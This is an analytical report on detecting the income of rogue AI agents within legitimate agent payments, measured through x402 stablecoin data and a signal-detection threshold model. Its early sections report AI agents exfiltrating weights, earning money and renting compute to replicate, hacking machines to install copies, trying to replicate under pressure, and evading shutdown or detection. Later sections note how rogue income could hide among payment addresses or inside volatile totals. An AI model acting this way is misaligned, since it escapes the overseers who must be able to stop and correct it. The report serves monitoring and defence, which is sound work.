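# Detecting the income of rogue AI agents amid legitimate AI agent commerce

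## What rogue agents are and why their money would be a warning sign

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, including payments, over many steps without a person approving each one. Most are *sanctioned agents*, which act and pay on behalf of an identifiable person or organisation that authorised them, as when a company's agent buys data from another company. A *rogue agent* runs and acquires resources outside the control of any person or organisation entitled to direct it. Rogue agents worry safety researchers mainly because they could multiply. An agent with an income can rent computers and run more copies of itself on them. A growing flow of money to rogue agents would therefore be an early sign that their population is growing. But this money is hard to identify because sanctioned agents earn and spend through the same channels.

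*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025), following the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes rogue AI as AI that has escaped human control and pursues its own goals. The definition above, by contrast, does not consider goals. If someone launches an agent with orders to make money and then loses the ability to stop it, the agent is rogue even though it is still following its orders. Some agents are neither rogue nor sanctioned. An agent directed by a fraudster using a pseudonym is not rogue, because the fraudster controls it, but it is not sanctioned either, because nobody can identify the fraudster. Payment data alone will rarely distinguish that agent from a rogue one.

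Much of the money in question moves on blockchains. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. They add entries in batches, and old entries are extremely hard to alter. On the large public blockchains, anyone can read the entries, and an ordinary payment shows the sending and receiving addresses, the amount and the time. A *wallet* is a cryptographic key pair that controls the funds at one of these addresses, and whoever holds the private key can sign payments out of it. Software can generate a wallet in a fraction of a second without anyone giving a name. A *stablecoin* is a blockchain token whose issuer aims to keep its value equal to that of a currency, as Circle does with USDC and the US dollar. An agent with a wallet and some dollar stablecoin can therefore pay in what are effectively dollars without a bank account. The public entries for its payments do not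 include the wallet owner's name or show whether the owner is a person.

### METR's account of rogue replication

In November 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published what it called the rogue replication threat model, a step-by-step description of how a harm could come about. First, someone steals or publishes a model's weights (the large file of numbers that makes up a trained model), or the model copies them out itself, and the developer can no longer simply switch it off. The rogue agents then earn money, spend it on computing capacity, and install more copies of the model there, which start earning too. Throughout, they have to evade attempts to shut them down. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits METR with making agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown a separate class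 of threat.

METR concluded that revenue was not a decisive barrier to this process, but it reached no consensus on how large a rogue population would get. Some factors could keep it small. Every extra agent at work adds another chance of detection, legitimate companies own far more of the specialised chips that run AI models, and sellers of computing capacity could learn to turn rogue customers away. But a great many of those chips are in places where nobody tracks them, some sellers ask for almost no identification, and governments have often struggled to eliminate networks of small independent cells. A rogue population could be too small to rival any large company and still be very hard to get rid of.

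METR gave the threat lower priority than others. One argument for doing so is that an agent working inside an AI company may already have access to large computing clusters and sensitive systems, so it could do serious damage without needing to earn money. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they use internally, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it was plausible that those agents could have launched a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working on their own while no person knows about them, and that they had some reason to do so. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* quotes an accompanying reassurance that agents of that period could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company. A rogue deployment of this kind runs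 on the company's computers and has no bills to pay, so looking for income would not reveal it.

The 2024 model is now part of the history of the subject, but one element of it, resource acquisition, recurs almost everywhere. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) compares the threat models of METR, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and lists resource acquisition among their key capabilities, alongside self-replication and self-improvement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds the evolutionary argument that once copies vary, those that make money more efficiently or better evade detection will displace the rest. If that is right, a rogue population would get better at both earning money and hiding it as it grew.

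### What tests have measured since

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, has produced the most systematic measurements. Its researchers started from the end result, an agent that replicates in the wild, and worked backwards to the abilities it would need, using a version of fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to trace how a system can fail. AISI's *RepliBench*, the benchmark that came out of this in 2025, covers four areas:

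- obtaining model weights, for instance by copying them off a server with security measures of varying strength;
- obtaining resources, meaning the money or the computing capacity to run new copies;
- replicating onto compute, which means deploying a working copy on a new system;
- persistence, or keeping access to that system and staying out of human control for extended periods.

The four areas contain 20 evaluations and 86 tasks (65 according to another passage of AISI's announcement). One task has the agent open an account with a cloud provider, and another has it create a Bitcoin wallet and send a transaction. Where possible, AISI simulated outside services such as payment processors.

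AISI ran seven leading models through the benchmark. The best of them, which Air and colleagues identify as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 of the 20 on their hardest variants. Models were good at any task with a well-defined interface, such as navigating compute providers' websites, renting machines of the right size and handling cryptocurrency. They had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. Every model failed the know-your-customer check, which banks and other financial firms use to verify the identity of new customers. Passing it in the test required a convincing selfie and a matching fake identity card. AISI concluded that models would face significant barriers to the traditional financial system without human helpers. It also expected better image generation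 to raise scores on the identity check substantially, so this barrier may well be temporary.

Models have since improved quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model in early 2023 succeeded on them less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The strongest models did best on the early stages, obtaining money and compute, and worst on installing themselves on new machines and staying there. By AISI's measurements, then, models are better at the tasks that would leave a financial trail than at those that would let them use the money to establish a lasting population.

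These scores come from simplified tasks that the agents attempted one at a time. A real attempt would require completing many such tasks in sequence without anyone noticing, which AISI judged the models of 2025 unlikely to manage. A model that cannot do RepliBench's component tasks probably cannot replicate, but a model that can do all of them might still fail to replicate. AISI had seen no evidence by then of models trying to replicate spontaneously, though Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Zhang and others in which more than half of the models tested did try when they had access to a computing cluster and came under operational pressure.

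In 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the copying stage from end to end. Their most successful agent broke into a machine and set up a working copy of an openly available model there in 81% of the runs it did not refuse, compared with 6% for a model from the same developer that was nine months older. The machines had weak defences, and the agents knew which ones to attack. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, hardened defences would stop most such attempts. Even so, AISI's finding that models struggle to install themselves on new machines describes 2025 better than 2026.

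As these abilities improved, AI companies gave replication a smaller place in their safety rules. Air and colleagues trace the change. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In 2024 it became only a checkpoint, and the 2026 version drops it from the relevant thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release. Neither change means that a company has stopped testing for the ability. But the ability alone may no longer delay a model's release, which makes signs of actual replication in the outside world more valuable.

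### The signpost argument

A *signpost* is an observable quantity chosen in advance because a change in it would shift the estimated likelihood of a threat. Choosing it in advance guards against the habit of finding a pattern in whatever the numbers happen to do. No published work seems to make the case for rogue income as a signpost from start to finish. Put together from its parts, it goes like this:

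1. A rogue population grows by running more copies, and every copy needs computing capacity.
2. Computing capacity costs money.
3. Money leaves records when it moves.
4. So the income of rogue agents should rise before their numbers do, or along with them, and someone who reads the records should be able to see it.

Rogue agents' need for computing capacity is hard to dispute. Better software can fit more copies onto the same machine, but only up to a point.

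Rogue agents need money for computing capacity only if they rent or buy it. Some may steal it, as the agents in Palisade's experiment did, or run unnoticed on an employer's machines. The signpost therefore covers only rogue agents that pay for their computing. These are still worth watching, because a paying customer can keep a rented machine for as long as the money lasts, whereas the owner of a hijacked machine may notice and take it back. To keep growing on rented machines, a population of agents has to bring in at least as much money as its computing costs.

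The claim about records looks stronger for rogue agents than for most other evaders. Banks keep records, but they also check identities, the only check that defeated every model AISI tested in the original RepliBench study. Blockchain payments require no identity check, and anyone can inspect them on the large public chains. The easiest way for a rogue agent to get paid is therefore also one of the easiest for outsiders to observe. But a record is of little use if whoever holds it doesn't report it. In the scenario fiction *AI 2027: Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025), a cloud provider notices several accounts making large cryptocurrency purchases of compute and works out that an AI is behind them. Instead of calling the authorities, the provider or one of its employees copies the model and sells access to it. The incentive is plausible, since a provider that reports a rogue customer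 loses the revenue, but the story is not evidence of what would happen.

Ånestrand's scenario also suggests that income could be a late warning sign. Most of the first rogue agents start with funds from the people who released them, so they can buy compute and multiply before they earn anything. Income would then lag behind their early growth and catch up only when the starting money ran out. Spending on compute would rise from the beginning, so it is worth measuring alongside income.

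How much a signpost reveals depends on how often it would move anyway. The usual way to express this is the likelihood ratio

P(income rises | rogue agents are multiplying) ÷ P(income rises | they are not).

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a rise has a 90% chance of appearing if rogue agents are multiplying and a 10% chance if they are not. The ratio of these chances is 9, so an analyst who thought the threat 5% likely should raise that estimate to about 32% after seeing the rise.

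### Why the total is hard to read

The calculation assumes that the analyst can see rogue income. The most nearly observable quantity is *aggregate agent revenue*, the sum of money received by all AI agents over a period, whoever controls them. When few sanctioned agents handled money, this total might have been close enough to rogue income to stand in for it. But AISI reports that people increasingly entrust agents with high-stakes activities such as asset transfers, and payment systems built for agents already carry millions of transactions. The total includes all of this activity.

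A blockchain entry for a sale lists two addresses, an amount and a time, whether the agent is authorized or rogue. It doesn't show who is entitled to direct the agent. If legitimate trade is growing quickly, total agent sales will rise in almost any month, whether or not rogue agents are multiplying. Suppose the probability of a rise in the example is 99% if they are multiplying and 95% if they aren't. The ratio is then about 1.04, and a rise that may run to millions of dollars moves the analyst's estimate only from 5% to 5.2%.

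## Establish how much money legitimate agents move

How easily rogue income blends into legitimate trade depends on how much money legitimate agents move. They move it through two different kinds of payment system. Visa, drawing on research it commissioned with the blockchain data firm Artemis, distinguishes macro commerce from micro commerce. In macro commerce, an agent acts for a person, for instance by booking a flight, and pays a typical consumer sum that suits the card networks. In micro commerce, one program pays another, usually well under a dollar, for a single answer from a data service or a small amount of computing time. Most of the micro commerce that outsiders can measure is paid in stablecoins on public blockchains.

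### Cards and checkouts

When an agent spends a person's money in a shop, the merchant and the bank need to know that the person agreed to it. Several companies have published protocols, or shared technical rules, for this. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) describes two. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a framework for verifying that a user authorised an agent's purchase. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and the payment processor Stripe, connects AI assistants to merchants so that users can buy things without leaving the conversation. The card networks also have their own schemes. Visa has the Trusted Agent Protocol and Visa Intelligent Commerce, which extend existing fraud and authorisation checks to purchases that an agent starts, and Mastercard has Agent Pay.

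Each of these purchases ordinarily has a cardholder whose identity a bank has checked. The bank, the card network and the shop keep the records, so outsiders know only what those companies publish. Shops also decide what agents may do on their sites. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reports that Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, while Amazon has blocked Meta's Muse agent. OpenAI launched a ChatGPT wallet late in 2026 to steer agents' purchases through retailers' own checkouts.

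### One x402 payment from request to settlement

Cards are poorly suited to very small payments. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites Stripe's standard US online rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, so the fee on a one-cent purchase would be about thirty times the price. By 1997, the web's engineers had reserved a status code, 402 or "Payment Required", for a future in which people routinely paid for pages. The code went unused until May 2025, when the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched *x402*, an open protocol that lets software pay for a web request in stablecoin. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, now looks after the protocol.

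A payment goes like this:

1. An agent asks a server for something, such as the text of a web page.
2. The server answers with code 402, a price and an address to pay.
3. The agent uses its wallet's private key to sign an authorisation for exactly that amount of USDC to move from its address to the seller's. It does this off the blockchain, so signing costs nothing.
4. The agent repeats its request with the signed authorisation attached.
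5. A *facilitator*, a service that submits x402 payments to the blockchain and pays the network fee, checks the authorisation and submits it.
6. The USDC moves from the buyer's address to the seller's, and the server delivers what the agent asked for. One completed payment recorded on the blockchain is a *settlement*.

The exchange takes about a second, according to Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026). The seller receives the full amount, and the facilitator pays the network fee. On the blockchain Base, that fee was roughly a fifth of a typical agent payment in August 2026. The public entry doesn't show what the buyer bought. It also doesn't show whether the buyer is an AI agent, since Hodge points out that any script can go through the same steps and leave an identical record.

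x402 has a younger competitor in the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo built with contributions from Visa. In its first few weeks after mid-March 2026 it settled about $25,000 over roughly 115,000 transactions. MPP is tiny so far, but it could become a problem for anyone trying to count machine payments, because it also handles payments in ordinary currency. Dune, a blockchain data company, includes only the MPP payments that settle on Tempo's blockchain in its public dataset. If customers moved from x402 to the card-funded side of MPP, the public total would fall without any fall in trade.

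The two kinds of system are also starting to overlap in other ways. Google has built x402 into AP2, and several of the card protocols are adding stablecoin payments. Visa expects an agent to use both kinds in a single task, perhaps paying for a few searches in stablecoin and then for a flight by card.

### Spending is not earning

Every settlement is spending for one party and income for the other. Published totals of "agent payments" measure what agents, or software resembling agents, spend, but the signpost concerns what agents earn.

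The amount agents pay differs from the amount they earn because the seller on x402 is usually a company's service. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* lists some of these sellers: Firecrawl charges a cent to extract the contents of a web page, Browserbase sells sessions in a remote browser, and Freepik sells image generation. Merit Systems sells business data through StableEnrich to sales teams, whose agents pay a few cents per request. Each of these payments adds to the total of agent payments, but the company that runs the service earns the money, not an agent.

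The published x402 totals are therefore a poor substitute for total agent revenue. They set an upper limit on what agents earn through x402, since agents cannot earn more there than all x402 sellers combined. But agents can also accept ordinary stablecoin transfers for work or make money trading tokens, and the x402 totals include neither.

Bitquery comes closest to a measure of earnings, because it looked at what each receiving address on Base took in. In August 2026, 54,383 addresses received at least one payment, and the median address received $2.50 over the month. Two in five received less than a dollar. Most did not last, either. Of the 80,642 addresses that took a payment in July, fewer than 6% took one in August. The busy sellers were far steadier:

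| Payments received in July | Sellers | Still selling in August |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 79,301 | 4.6% |
| 10 to 99 | 985 | 71.1% |
| 100 to 999 | 261 | 91.6% |
| 1,000 or more | 95 | 96.8% |

A rogue agent that paid its computing bills mainly by selling many small services on Base would probably be among the 1,341 sellers in the lower three rows, which are few enough for investigators to check by hand. However, an agent could spread its sales over many addresses, and Bitquery's figures don't separate agents that sell from companies that sell. Dune's dataset doesn't separate agents from companies either, because it classifies every agentic payment as business-to-business commerce. Jin and colleagues count 84,314 sellers and 16,892 buyers over 30 days but don't say how many are agents. None of these sources measures what legitimate agents earn, so the baseline needed for the signpost is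 missing.

### Why the x402 totals disagree

The many figures for agent spending range from hundreds of thousands of dollars a month to billions. Levine compares three for the same 30-day period. Bloomberg had reported $24 million in agent payments, citing the x402 protocol's own website, x402.org. The data company Allium found roughly $3 million on the blockchains. Lucas Shin, an analyst at Artemis, then removed wallets that repeatedly paid themselves or cycled money between addresses, which left $1.6 million. Shin was trying to exclude *manufactured payments*, meaning payments between addresses under common control that reflect no outside demand.

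Visa's figure also comes from Artemis, with suspected manufactured and test payments removed, but it covers the period from the launch in May 2025 to 21 April 2026. Hodge counts all the money that passed through known facilitators on three blockchains. The analytics company Chainalysis leads with the number of payments instead of their total value. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Chainalysis counted over 138 million payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87% of them were for less than 10 cents.

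Jin and colleagues describe their method the most clearly. They collected the transactions that 21 known facilitators had submitted on Base from 105 published addresses and extracted the buyer, seller and amount from each. They kept a payment only if the ledger also showed a USDC transfer that matched on all three, then removed duplicates. Bitquery used a much broader definition, counting every USDC payment in which one party signs an authorisation and another submits it.

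| Source | Period | Blockchains | What it includes | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine, from x402.org | one 30-day period | unspecified | unspecified | – | $24 million |
| Levine, from Allium | the same 30 days | unspecified | payments on the blockchains | – | about $3 million |
| Levine, from Artemis | the same 30 days | unspecified | the same, less suspected manufactured payments | – | $1.6 million |
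| Visa, from Artemis | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | mostly Base, Solana, Polygon | x402 payments, less suspected manufactured and test payments | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Hodge | May 2025 to about September 2026 | Base, Solana, Polygon | everything settled through known facilitators | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Grigera Naón, from Chainalysis | mid-2025 to third quarter of 2026 | Base | x402 payments | over 138 million | – |
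| Jin and colleagues | 30 days to about 3 August 2026 | Base | USDC payments through 21 known facilitators | 11.64 million | $639,049 |
| Bitquery | August 2026 | Base, Polygon, Arbitrum, Ethereum, Optimism | all USDC payments with this type of signed authorisation | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |

The estimates differ much less when converted to monthly rates. Hodge's $52.7 million over about 16 months is about $3.3 million a month, close to Allium's $3 million. Visa's $15.0 million over a little more than 11 months is about $1.3 million a month, close to the $1.6 million left after Shin's filter. So x402 has carried around $3 million a month before filtering and about half that after. Jin and colleagues' figure is lower still, partly because it covers only Base.

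The two outliers are x402.org's $24 million and Bitquery's $2.59 billion. Levine doesn't explain the first. Bitquery explains that the type of signed authorisation x402 uses is older than x402 and open to anyone, so the second figure includes other transfers. About 88% of the $2.59 billion went through one contract on the blockchain Arbitrum that people use to move USDC between blockchains. Another $87 million went through a trading venue on Polygon. The same authorisation also pays for purchases at ordinary merchants on Base. None of that is agents buying services, though it could easily be reported that way.

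Bitquery then used the size and destination of payments to pick out the ones that look like they came from agents. It puts their combined value on Base and Polygon at about $57,000 in August. This is probably too low, because Bitquery gives the same value for a single loop on Polygon, in which a few hundred addresses sent a few dozen others 5.7 million payments of one cent each. The busiest buyer on Base, paying about 0.7 cents three times a second, would have spent roughly another $55,000 that month. Even with that added, the total is only a little over $100,000.

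Visa describes the average payment on both x402 and MPP as a fraction of a cent, but its own totals work out to about 14 cents per payment for x402 and 22 cents for MPP. A typical payment may well be under a cent, with a few large ones raising the average.

Even a clear counting rule can miss payments if the list of facilitators is incomplete. Bitquery found that 20 wallets, all funded from one source, submitted nine in ten payments on Base, but it couldn't work out who ran them. The only address publicly labeled as Coinbase's x402 facilitator settled no payments in the period. *x402 on Polygon* (Jun, 2026) explains that Artemis keeps its detailed filtering rules secret so that projects can't design their payments around them. This is sensible, but it means outsiders can't check Artemis's $1.6 million figure. The filters also don't show how much of the remaining trade comes from agents, a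 share that Hodge puts at no more than 7.5%.

Nearly all these publishers have something to sell. Levine is an investment partner at a16z crypto, a venture capital firm that backs crypto companies, so the article's low figure runs against the firm's apparent interest. Visa paid for the research with Artemis, contributed to MPP and, like Mastercard, Stripe and Google, belongs to the foundation behind x402. Artemis, Allium, Chainalysis and Bitquery sell blockchain data or analysis, and Bitquery's article ends with an invitation to use its product. Hodge writes for TRM Labs, which sells compliance tools, and concludes that agentic commerce will need "agentic compliance". Jin and colleagues work at Zhejiang University, some of them also at a blockchain security institute, and are the only ones in the table not marketing a payment or data service.

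### A small and unsteady flow

The number of x402 payments can change several-fold within months. According to Cryptopolitan (2026), a trade newsletter, the weekly count rose from under 1 million in March to 8.7 million in the week of 17 August, the highest of the year. That week's payments were worth $367,950, or about 4 cents each. Chainalysis's cumulative count doesn't show such swings because it can only go up. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* reports that Base took roughly three quarters to reach 100 million payments and that growth was already slowing in early 2026.

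One operator can account for much of the traffic. In January 2026 Polygon overtook the other blockchains in x402 payments, by Artemis's filtered count. Jun found that 30 new wallets made 91.8% of Polygon's payments over the following two weeks, almost all for one cent to the same address. Around 1 February those wallets almost stopped paying. They may have belonged to a customer testing a real service or to someone inflating the numbers, and Jun couldn't tell which from the blockchain. On Base, the buyer that pays three times a second made 13.2 million payments in 52 days. At that rate it would account for around 80% of the payments Bitquery counted there in August, and the count would drop sharply if its owner switched it off.

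Dollar totals have grown much less than payment counts. On the blockchains that Bitquery could follow all year, the number of payments slightly more than tripled between January and August 2026, while their total value barely changed. Payment counts therefore exaggerate how fast the money is growing, and dollar totals matter more for a signpost about whether rogue agents can pay their bills.

### What agents buy for consumers

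For card and checkout systems, the obvious figure is the value of purchases that agents completed in 2026. Digiday appears to provide it, citing an eMarketer forecast that US online sales "completed through end-to-end agentic commerce" will reach $1.44 billion in 2026, $1.59 billion in 2027, $1.76 billion in 2028 and $2.17 trillion in 2030. Taken literally, the forecast has sales rising more than a thousandfold between 2028 and 2030.

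The numbers make sense if they are all in trillions. Growth from 1.76 to 2.17 in two years is about 11% a year, the same as in the earlier years. The $1.44 trillion figure is also close to total US online retail sales. SAP's *The state of e-commerce* (2026) cites a US Census Bureau figure of $326.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 trillion a year before allowing for the busier holiday season.

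EMARKETER's (2026) description of the series fits this reading. The forecast covers goods and services ordered over the internet in a scenario where agents handle the full purchase, from noticing a need to paying, and where today's barriers of trust and technical standards have eased. The baseline assumes that people still direct their own purchases. Lamb's *How End-to-End Agentic Commerce Could Affect Ecommerce Sales* estimates that full adoption would put US online sales nearly 12% above that baseline by 2030. The $1.44 is therefore almost certainly in trillions of dollars and covers all online shopping in a hypothetical scenario, so it should not be quoted as what agents bought in 2026.

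No good replacement exists. State of AI, which tracks predictions about the industry, noted before the 2026 holiday season that no major retailer had published its sales completed end to end by an agent. The data from November and December 2026 didn't fill the gap, though they cover nearly everything around it:

- **Purchases by agents.** Salesforce, which sells shopping agents to retailers, found that about 8% of shoppers had ever used an agent to buy something on their behalf, according to KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*. This is a share of people and says nothing about how much they spent.
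- **Orders through AI channels.** Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, reported 6.6 times as many orders through AI channels over the Black Friday weekend as in 2025. etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) gives the merchants' total sales that weekend as $18.1 billion, but there is no figure for how much of this came through AI.
- **Visits from AI services.** In Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), visits to US shopping sites from AI services are up 91% on the year before. Adobe counts people who click on a link in a chatbot or AI browser, so a person may well have made the purchase. Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) adds that Adobe doesn't give the share of visits or revenue that came from AI. Adobe also sells a product that helps brands appear in AI answers.
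- **Sales that AI influenced.** Salesforce forecast that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of online sales worldwide in the week to Cyber Monday, 21% of the total, as IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026) reports. Influence includes recommending a product that a person then buys. Salesforce got the figure by extrapolating from its own and other companies' data with assumptions about the market.

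The firms disagree on whether AI visitors are more likely to buy than other visitors. Adobe found that visits from AI services were 72% more likely than other visits to end in a purchase. Quantum Metric, another analytics firm, found that in the five days before Cyber Monday, 3.01% of AI visits led to a purchase, against 3.82% of all visits. According to etailment, automated shopping agents also placed far fewer orders than human shoppers. In a survey by the identity company Okta, cited by Digiday, 67% of respondents said they were unlikely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first.

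The 8% figure still shows that consumer purchases by agents are probably much larger than x402 payments. Salesforce expected people to spend $357 billion online worldwide in that one week. If agents completed only one dollar in every 10,000 of that, the total would be about $36 million, more than double Visa's adjusted total for x402 over its first 11 months. The true amount would be lower only if the 8% of shoppers who have let an agent buy for them put less than one dollar in 800 of their online spending through agents, assuming they spend about as much as everyone else. This seems unlikely, though some may have tried an agent only once, and some may have approved the purchase at the last step, in which case the software was not acting as an agent in the sense used here.

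An upper limit is easier to find. Canaves's *US Ecommerce 2026* estimates that "AI-driven" sales will be 3.2% of US online retail in 2026. At the first quarter's rate of sales, this is about $42 billion a year. For general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, the category includes sales that the assistant only influenced. EMARKETER's *Retailers' AI Tools Will Account for the Majority of AI-Driven Ecommerce Sales* (2026) attributes most of the total to retailers' own assistants, such as Amazon's and Walmart's. US purchases that agents completed are an unknown and probably small part of the $42 billion.

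### What forecasters expect

Canaves expects the AI-driven share to reach 15.8% in 2030. If online sales as a whole keep growing at 7% or 8% a year, AI-driven sales would grow by about 60% a year and reach roughly $280 billion. The consultancy Bain forecasts $300 billion to $500 billion for the US in 2030, counting purchases that agents initiate, influence or complete. McKinsey's *The agentic commerce opportunity* forecasts up to $1 trillion of US retail revenue that agents "orchestrate". The investment firm Activant Capital cites a Morgan Stanley range of $190 billion to $385 billion but doubts that such projections address the right question. Activant thinks the question is where agents create enough value to change how people shop.

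These forecasts differ by a factor of five, partly because each firm has its own definition of what an agent must do for a sale to count. They all include sales in which a person makes the final decision, not just payments made by agents, so using one to estimate the growth of legitimate agent payments would overstate the growth in money that agents themselves control. Consultancies that advise retailers on AI also have a reason to make the market look large.

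Claims about machine payments have been bolder, with fewer numbers to support them. Eric Jardine, the head of research at Chainalysis, told Grigera Naón that the trend "is likely to be exponential" because more buyers attract more sellers and vice versa. Payment networks can reasonably be expected to grow this way, but in 2026 machine payments grew mostly in number and hardly at all in dollar value.

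Legitimate trade on public blockchains may grow large enough to hide rogue income, but for the most part it hasn't yet. An extra $100,000 a month of rogue sales through x402 would add about 6% to the $1.6 million that remained after Artemis's filtering. An analyst could notice that increase if the totals were steady, but they are so volatile that a single customer starting or stopping a test could hide it. Volatility is therefore currently a bigger obstacle than the amount of legitimate trade. On card systems, $100,000 a month would already be too small to notice in any total, but the identity checks that stopped every model in AISI's original tests also make those systems harder for a rogue agent to use without human help. Combining card purchases and blockchain payments into one total for agent commerce would make rogue income on blockchains harder to see, because card purchases are so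 much larger.

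## Calculate when total agent revenue stops being informative

Total agent revenue is informative about rogue agents only while their income is larger than the error in predicting the rest of the trade. For example, an observer could notice an extra $100,000 a month of rogue sales on x402 only if they could predict the other sales there to within $100,000 a month. No published work appears to have calculated when the total stops being informative, but physicists and chemists often have to find a small signal on top of a large background, and their methods apply here.

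### The detection threshold

The total that agents receive in a month is

T = L + R

where L is the legitimate flow and R the rogue flow. L has to include everything that isn't rogue, even manufactured payments and the income of fraudsters' agents, because all of it is in the total. The analyst sees only T. To estimate R, the analyst forecasts L and subtracts it from T, which leaves R plus the forecasting error.

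Signal detection theory deals with decisions like this. *Beyond detection rate* explains the simplest version, in which an observer has one measure of evidence. The measure tends to be higher when a signal is present than when there is only noise, but the two ranges overlap. The observer picks a cut-off and reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds it. A report is a hit if a signal is present and a false alarm if there is only noise. A signal that falls below the cut-off is a miss. Raising the cut-off gives fewer false alarms but more misses. To get fewer of both, the observer needs a stronger signal or less noise.

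For agent revenue, the noise is the forecasting error. Let e be its typical size relative to L (one standard deviation). If e is 20%, L will be within 20% of the forecast in about two months out of three. One error width is then e × L dollars. If the analyst wants an excess of k error widths before taking it seriously, rogue income shows in the total once

R > k × e × L.

Particle physicists use a similar rule. *Discovery Sensitivity for a Counting Experiment with Background Uncertainty* (Canonero and Cowan, 2026) considers an experiment that expects b background events, with an uncertainty of σ in that number. A signal of s events should then stand out by about s ÷ √(b + σ²) error widths, where b allows for chance variation in the count and σ² allows for not knowing the true average. Chance variation hardly matters for payments. At 14 cents each, Visa's average for x402, $1 million a month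 is about 7 million payments. Chance would typically move that count by about 2,700, or 0.04%, while a 20% forecasting error is 1.4 million payments. Leaving out b gives s ÷ σ, and setting this equal to k gives the threshold above. Observing more payments therefore won't help much, because it reduces only the error from chance, which is already tiny.

The choice of k depends on which mistakes the analyst can tolerate. Lloyd Currie, a chemist at what is now NIST, the US measurement institute, worked out the standard definitions of detection limits in 1968, according to NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*. A laboratory that knows its background level well and accepts a 5% rate of false alarms should report a detection when a reading is at least 1.64 error widths above the background. But a substance whose true level is 1.64 widths above the background will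 give a lower reading half the time. To be detected 95% of the time, its true level has to be 3.29 widths above the background. The example below uses k = 2, which is fairly lenient. Rogue income equal to two error widths would be detected at the 1.64 cut-off in about 64% of months.

### A worked case

Suppose legitimate flow starts at L0 and is multiplied by a every month, while rogue flow starts at R0 and is multiplied by b. Rogue income reaches the threshold when R0 × bᵗ = k × e × L0 × aᵗ. Solving for t gives the wait in months:

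t = ln(k × e × L0 ÷ R0) ÷ ln(b ÷ a)

If b is no larger than a, rogue income never rises relative to legitimate income, so if it is hidden at the start, it stays hidden.

Suppose legitimate flow is $1 million a month and grows by 15% a month, rogue flow is $5,000 a month and grows by 25%, e is 20%, and k is 2. These numbers are invented, but the $1 million is realistic for x402. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates independent trade on the blockchain Base at between $188,000 and $20.3 million over 280 days, or roughly $20,000 to $2.2 million a month.

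The threshold starts at 2 × 20% × $1 million = $400,000, which is 80 times the rogue flow. The wait is ln(80) ÷ ln(1.25 ÷ 1.15) = 4.382 ÷ 0.0834, or about 53 months.

| Month | Legitimate flow | Threshold | Rogue flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | $400,000 | $5,000 |
| 12 | $5.4 million | $2.1 million | $73,000 |
| 24 | $29 million | $11 million | $1.1 million |
| 36 | $153 million | $61 million | $15 million |
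| 48 | $819 million | $328 million | $224 million |
| 53 | $1.65 billion | $659 million | $684 million |

Rogue flow passes the threshold shortly before month 53, at about $620 million a month, after growing more than 120,000-fold. It takes this long because the threshold grows too, doubling about every five months along with legitimate trade. Neither growth rate would plausibly last that long, so this isn't a forecast.

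The same threshold gives the date after which the total can no longer reveal a given amount of rogue income. Suppose a government wanted to know whether rogue agents were earning $1 million a month. At the start of the example, the total would show this, because the threshold is $400,000. Legitimate growth would raise the threshold past $1 million in less than seven months, and from then on rogue income of that size could go undetected. The $5,000 a month that rogue agents earn at the start would have been detectable only while legitimate flow was below $12,500.

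With e at 20% and k at 2, an analyst cannot detect from the total any rogue flow smaller than 40% of the legitimate flow. For the $1.6 million a month of x402 trade that Artemis counted after filtering, that limit would be $640,000 a month. To notice an extra $100,000 a month, the analyst would have to predict legitimate trade to within about 3%.

Even these numbers are slightly optimistic. Canonero and Cowan's short formula works best when the signal is small compared with the background, but here it is 40% of the background. Their full formula, which assumes the background estimate comes from a limited sample, puts the excess in the worked case at about 1.8 error widths instead of 2.

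### Why a rising total is weak evidence

Tracking the total's growth rate works even less well than comparing the total with a forecast. In the first month of the example, the total rises from $1,005,000 to $1,156,250, or 15.05%. Without rogue agents it would have risen by 15%, a difference of 0.05 percentage points.

The effect is so small because rogue agents' extra 10 points of growth are weighted by their share of total revenue, which is 0.5%. Even around month 53, when their share is 29%, they raise the growth of total revenue only from 15% to about 17.9%.

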